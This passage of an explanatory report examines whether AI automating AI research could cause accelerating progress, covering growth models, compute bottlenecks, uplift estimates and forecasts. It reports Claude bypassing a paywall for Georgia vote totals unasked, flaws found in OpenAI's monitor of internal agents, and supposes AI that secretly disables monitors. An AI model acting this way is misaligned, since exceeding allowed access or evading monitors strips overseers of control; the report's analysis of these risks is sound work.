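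That is a strong argument about speed but a less reassuring one about control. Someone who directs ten times as many experiments is closer to the position of Conitzer's rubber-stamping reviewers, and choosing the goal doesn't guarantee them much influence over how a model pursues it.

Anthropic has already seen a small example. Bot Mutiny reports that during an internal statistics project, Claude bypassed a paywall to collect vote totals from the state of Georgia, though nobody had asked it to. Anthropic says Claude didn't reach individual voters' records. People had set the goal and Claude chose how to pursue it, so this is what Samuel called a "subsidiary intention", not a sign that Claude had goals of its own.

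Companies need good monitoring to catch such behaviour, particularly in agents that work on the next model. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored its internal agents up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its production system, but METR hasn't verified this.

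## Growth models and forecasts of AI research done by AI

METR put the pace of Anthropic's progress in October 2026 at about 1.9 times its earlier level. That pace might double again, stay the same or fall as the easy gains run out. Economists have long used growth models to study how research drives technology, and these models show what each outcome would require.

### Speeding up, holding steady or fading

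Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month on a fixed set of computers. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

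Suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The pair needs three papers for its doubling and finishes them in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. If each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, every doubling takes the same amount of time.

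A standard equation for growth through research, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also uses, describes the same contest:

growth rate of A = constant × L^λ × A^(−β)

A is software efficiency, or how much a given amount of computing power can achieve, and L is research labour. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1, so doubling their number less than doubles the rate of progress. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

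A company with human researchers has to keep hiring to stop the growth rate from falling. If AI does the research instead, more efficient software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate then depends on A^(λ−β), and progress accelerates if the returns parameter, r = λ/β, is above 1. Roughly, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

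Suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months. If r is 1.4, λ is 0.7, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 6.7 months | 6 months | 5.2 months |
| Third doubling | 7.4 months | 6 months | 4.5 months |
| Total gain after two years | about 11 times | 16 times | about 38 times |

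Explosive growth and growth that fizzles out look much alike at first. At r = 1.4, efficiency would become infinite just under four years after the start, but the second doubling would be only a few weeks shorter than the first.

The returns parameter, r, determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but r alone doesn't determine how quickly the pace changes. Forethought ignores duplicated work, which makes λ equal to 1, so each doubling at r = 0.7 takes 35% longer than the last, compared with 11% in the table. In any version, r must eventually fall, because research can't improve software beyond its physical limits.

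### Estimating the returns

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For algorithms in general, Forethought divides a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. This gives an r of about 4, an estimate Forethought treats with great caution.

It also collects more careful estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming and 0.8 for computer chess. The range for image recognition runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so the true value could be above or below 1 even in this relatively well-studied field.

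Forethought raises its estimate to between 1 and 4 to allow for better scaffolds, fine-tuning and new abilities, which are only partly reflected in efficiency figures. It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, because all the historical gains came while computing power was growing and some may have depended on that growth. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, reports estimates above and below 1 for three fields of AI, and warns that the data on research effort and results are poor.

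The data for estimating r are poor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of AI's efficiency gains that range from 3 to 10 times a year. If research effort triples every year, the lower figure gives an r of 1 and the higher one gives about 2.1.

Ideas get harder to find, as sceptics often point out. In fields from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research. But β already accounts for this, and r can still be above 1. Forethought cites an estimate of about 7 for r in computer hardware, although this may be too high. Hardware progress still didn't explode, because cheaper chips couldn't design their successors by themselves.

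### When computing power runs short

AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as labour, and better software doesn't give a company more chips. Economists combine two such inputs in a production function. With equal weights, it is

research output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is computing power for experiments, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily labour can replace it. The table shows what happens when labour grows but computing power doesn't.

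| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | no limit |

With an elasticity of 0.5, an infinite number of AI researchers could at most double a laboratory's output. At 0.8 the ceiling is eight times as high, but a laboratory that increased its labour tenfold would still be far below it.

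In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) prove that when the elasticity is below 1 and computing power stays fixed, an explosion can happen only if improvements get easier to find as software advances. They consider this implausible, partly because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and staff from how four AI companies changed their mix of the two between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their first estimate was 2.58, which would make the two inputs easy to swap. But experiments near the frontier need more computing power as models grow. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, the estimate fell to about zero, which would make an intelligence explosion very unlikely.

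They had only 27 observations and didn't know how much computing power most of the companies used for research. They assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. An error in that ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did, and they concede that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024.

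The dispute is largely about whether researchers need large experiments. Forethought replies to the sceptics that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. It adds that AI systems doing research could design experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the result was clear. These are good replies if small experiments are enough. If researchers must test ideas near the frontier, better algorithms help less, because companies also use them to train larger frontier models, which require larger experiments.

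Training time is another limit, because an AI that does research can't improve itself every week if each new model needs months of training. Forethought suggests that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, for example, a company could train in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. This would delay an intelligence explosion without necessarily preventing it, but each model would improve less than it could have.

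### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

The same mathematics helps to interpret Anthropic's report that its engineers merge eight times as much code as before. Kwa used it to estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which AI tools multiply a researcher's useful output. In this calculation, the two inputs are code and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking and writing. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, AI doesn't help with the rest and the elasticity is 1, then

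researcher uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The uplift hardly depends on the elasticity. It is 2.75 if the elasticity is 0.5 and 2.91 if it is 2. In the first case, more code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers would cut coding to 17% of their time. To produce eight times as much code in that time, they would have to write it 23 times as fast. In the second case, they would spend 83% of their time on code and write it less than five times as fast.

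The estimate depends much more on what the code is worth. Kwa gets an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7 if AI mainly speeds up less important code, and settles on about 2.5. If AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, a rough figure from METR's early trial, the uplift is closer to 2. If it writes 1.5 times as many lines and half of the remaining code is nearly worthless, the eightfold increase in code shrinks to 2.7-fold and the uplift to 1.6. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

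Researcher uplift is also larger than the effect on overall progress, which depends on computing power as well. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

overall speed-up = researcher uplift^0.55

An uplift of 2.8 then makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of 3.5. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, from spring 2026, gave a more sceptical estimate. An uplift of 1.6, Greenblatt's figure at the time, would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast, too little to explain the jump in Claude Mythos Preview's scores. Todd thought an unusually large training run or luck was a more likely explanation.

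### Is the loop strong enough?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measured models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a twelvefold gain in efficiency raises a model's score by about 16 points. They put the returns to research at 1, so the acceleration can sustain itself only if those 16 points also raise research effort about twelvefold, or roughly 15% per point.

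Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on programmers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff said AI had multiplied their output by four. Even if they were right, output rose by only about 9% per point. By this estimate, the feedback loop existed but was too weak to sustain an acceleration.

However, an average over 16 points may not show a recent change. If all of the uplift from AI had come over the last eight points, the recent gain would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say that the effect has been growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

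METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November, gave them and others more to work with. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages:

1. Better models provide more research labour.
2. More labour increases total research effort, even if computing power doesn't grow any faster.
3. More research effort produces better models.

Davidson now thinks that better models add much more labour than he had expected, because a moderate rise in scores brought a large increase in labour. He has also slightly raised his estimate of how much progress a given amount of effort produces, since some recent progress, such as the gains from reinforcement learning, seems to have come more easily than before. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should raise that second estimate further, because something else must have made progress faster.

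His view of computing power changed less. The pace of progress has roughly doubled while computing power kept growing at its usual rate, which he says rules out the strongest bottleneck views. The production function shows roughly which views those are. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. With equal weights, and if progress is proportional to research output, no amount of labour could produce that speed-up at an elasticity below about 0.43. At 0.5, it would take nearly six times the labour, which is possible but more than Kwa's estimate suggests. At 0.8, it would take only about three times the labour, and the speed-up would still be far below the ceiling of 16.

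Bottlenecks could therefore appear later, and Davidson considers those views the most plausible anyway. He finds an intelligence explosion more likely than he did before but says it "could go either way".

### Algorithms that depend on scale

Davidson also leaves open a related objection, that many algorithms are useful only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been about 2.5 times a year at the frontier but only 1.5 times a year in small models. They illustrate an extreme case with

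capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is the computing power used for training. Improving the algorithms helps until A reaches T, and after that it does nothing until the company trains with more computing power. With T fixed at 100, for example, capability can't rise above 10,000, however clever the AI researchers are.

The history may have a different explanation, though. Companies expected their computing power to grow every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that worked at large scale. If that growth stopped, they might look for other kinds of algorithms and find them. METR saw no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic over the next year, and Davidson counts this as evidence against the objection. But Anthropic's computing power was still growing when METR looked.

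Progress could also come in spurts. If one part of a system already runs at half its maximum efficiency, research can at most double that efficiency. AI may rapidly improve the parts that are easy to test, then stall on the rest, so a system might make extraordinary progress in mathematics and remain mediocre at work that is harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely in areas such as programming and mathematics than across all abilities.

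Dependence on human work can cause a similar stall. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes running more AI researchers on the same computers from enabling them to do tasks that only people could do before. A thousand extra copies help little if they all wait for a person to choose the next project. The model leaves out bottlenecks in training and experiments, so research could still stall even if AI could take over every human task.

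Companies can relieve some of these shortages by using revenue from better models to buy chips and data. This feedback loop is slower than one that runs through software alone, and it depends on more than technology. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### What forecasters expect

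On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published much bolder forecasts than Davidson's. They all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

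They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of their full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

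The agreement among these methods is less impressive than it looks because they share much of their evidence. Most rely on Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of those data, so an error in either could shift several dates at once. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions.

Their forecasts have moved a lot in a year. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model. By April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) hardly changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and felt somewhat more confident. Yet even the most aggressive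 version of their August model gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they now think had happened by November. They deserve credit for publishing this error, but it is a good reason to distrust forecasts that are precise to the month.

Other forecasters have been more cautious. METR's 2025 *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reported a pilot study of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). According to Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029.

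Effective compute combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that these three grow by factors of about 1.5, 2.5 and 3 a year. If only algorithmic progress sped up, it would have to become more than five times as fast to triple the growth rate of effective compute. METR's estimate for Anthropic therefore doesn't show that the forecasters were wrong.

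Opinions also differ among people who follow AI closely. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but it also reports many sceptics.

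Researchers inside the companies know the most about the work, but surveys of them are small. Todd describes one at Anthropic in which one of 18 researchers thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level colleague. Four others gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after further discussion. METR doubted an earlier survey of Anthropic staff because of its framing, coarse questions and small size. Such surveys can show where models still do badly, which benchmarks may miss, but they can't give a reliable date for the automation of AI research.

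Growth models are useful for showing which measurements would settle the argument. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no public figures on how much companies spend on running AI for research. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing used for internal coding rose 100-fold in six months, but not what the share was, so it could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

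### Faster progress and control

The growth equations have no term for whether AI systems follow instructions. AI systems that obeyed every order would produce the same growth curve as equally productive ones that secretly disabled their monitors. A high r is therefore evidence about the speed of progress, and judging whether people can still correct or stop the systems requires other evidence.

Faster progress makes both harder. A two-month safety review fits easily between models that arrive every six months, but not between models that arrive every three weeks. Progress could cause this problem even if it was slowing down. Forethought calculates that if the first doubling took one month and r were 0.7, so that each doubling took longer than the last, software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year. Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as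 fast even if it doesn't keep accelerating, and says "we can't handle that".

A company can choose to go slower than its technology allows. In the model, research labour rises with efficiency only because the company keeps using its computers to run AI researchers. It could instead use some of them for safety tests or leave them idle. Forethought suggests that companies set a limit in advance, such as five times the recent pace of software progress, and not exceed it without stronger security, monitoring and outside approval. For this to work, a company would have to measure its pace continuously, and its competitors would have to accept a similar limit.
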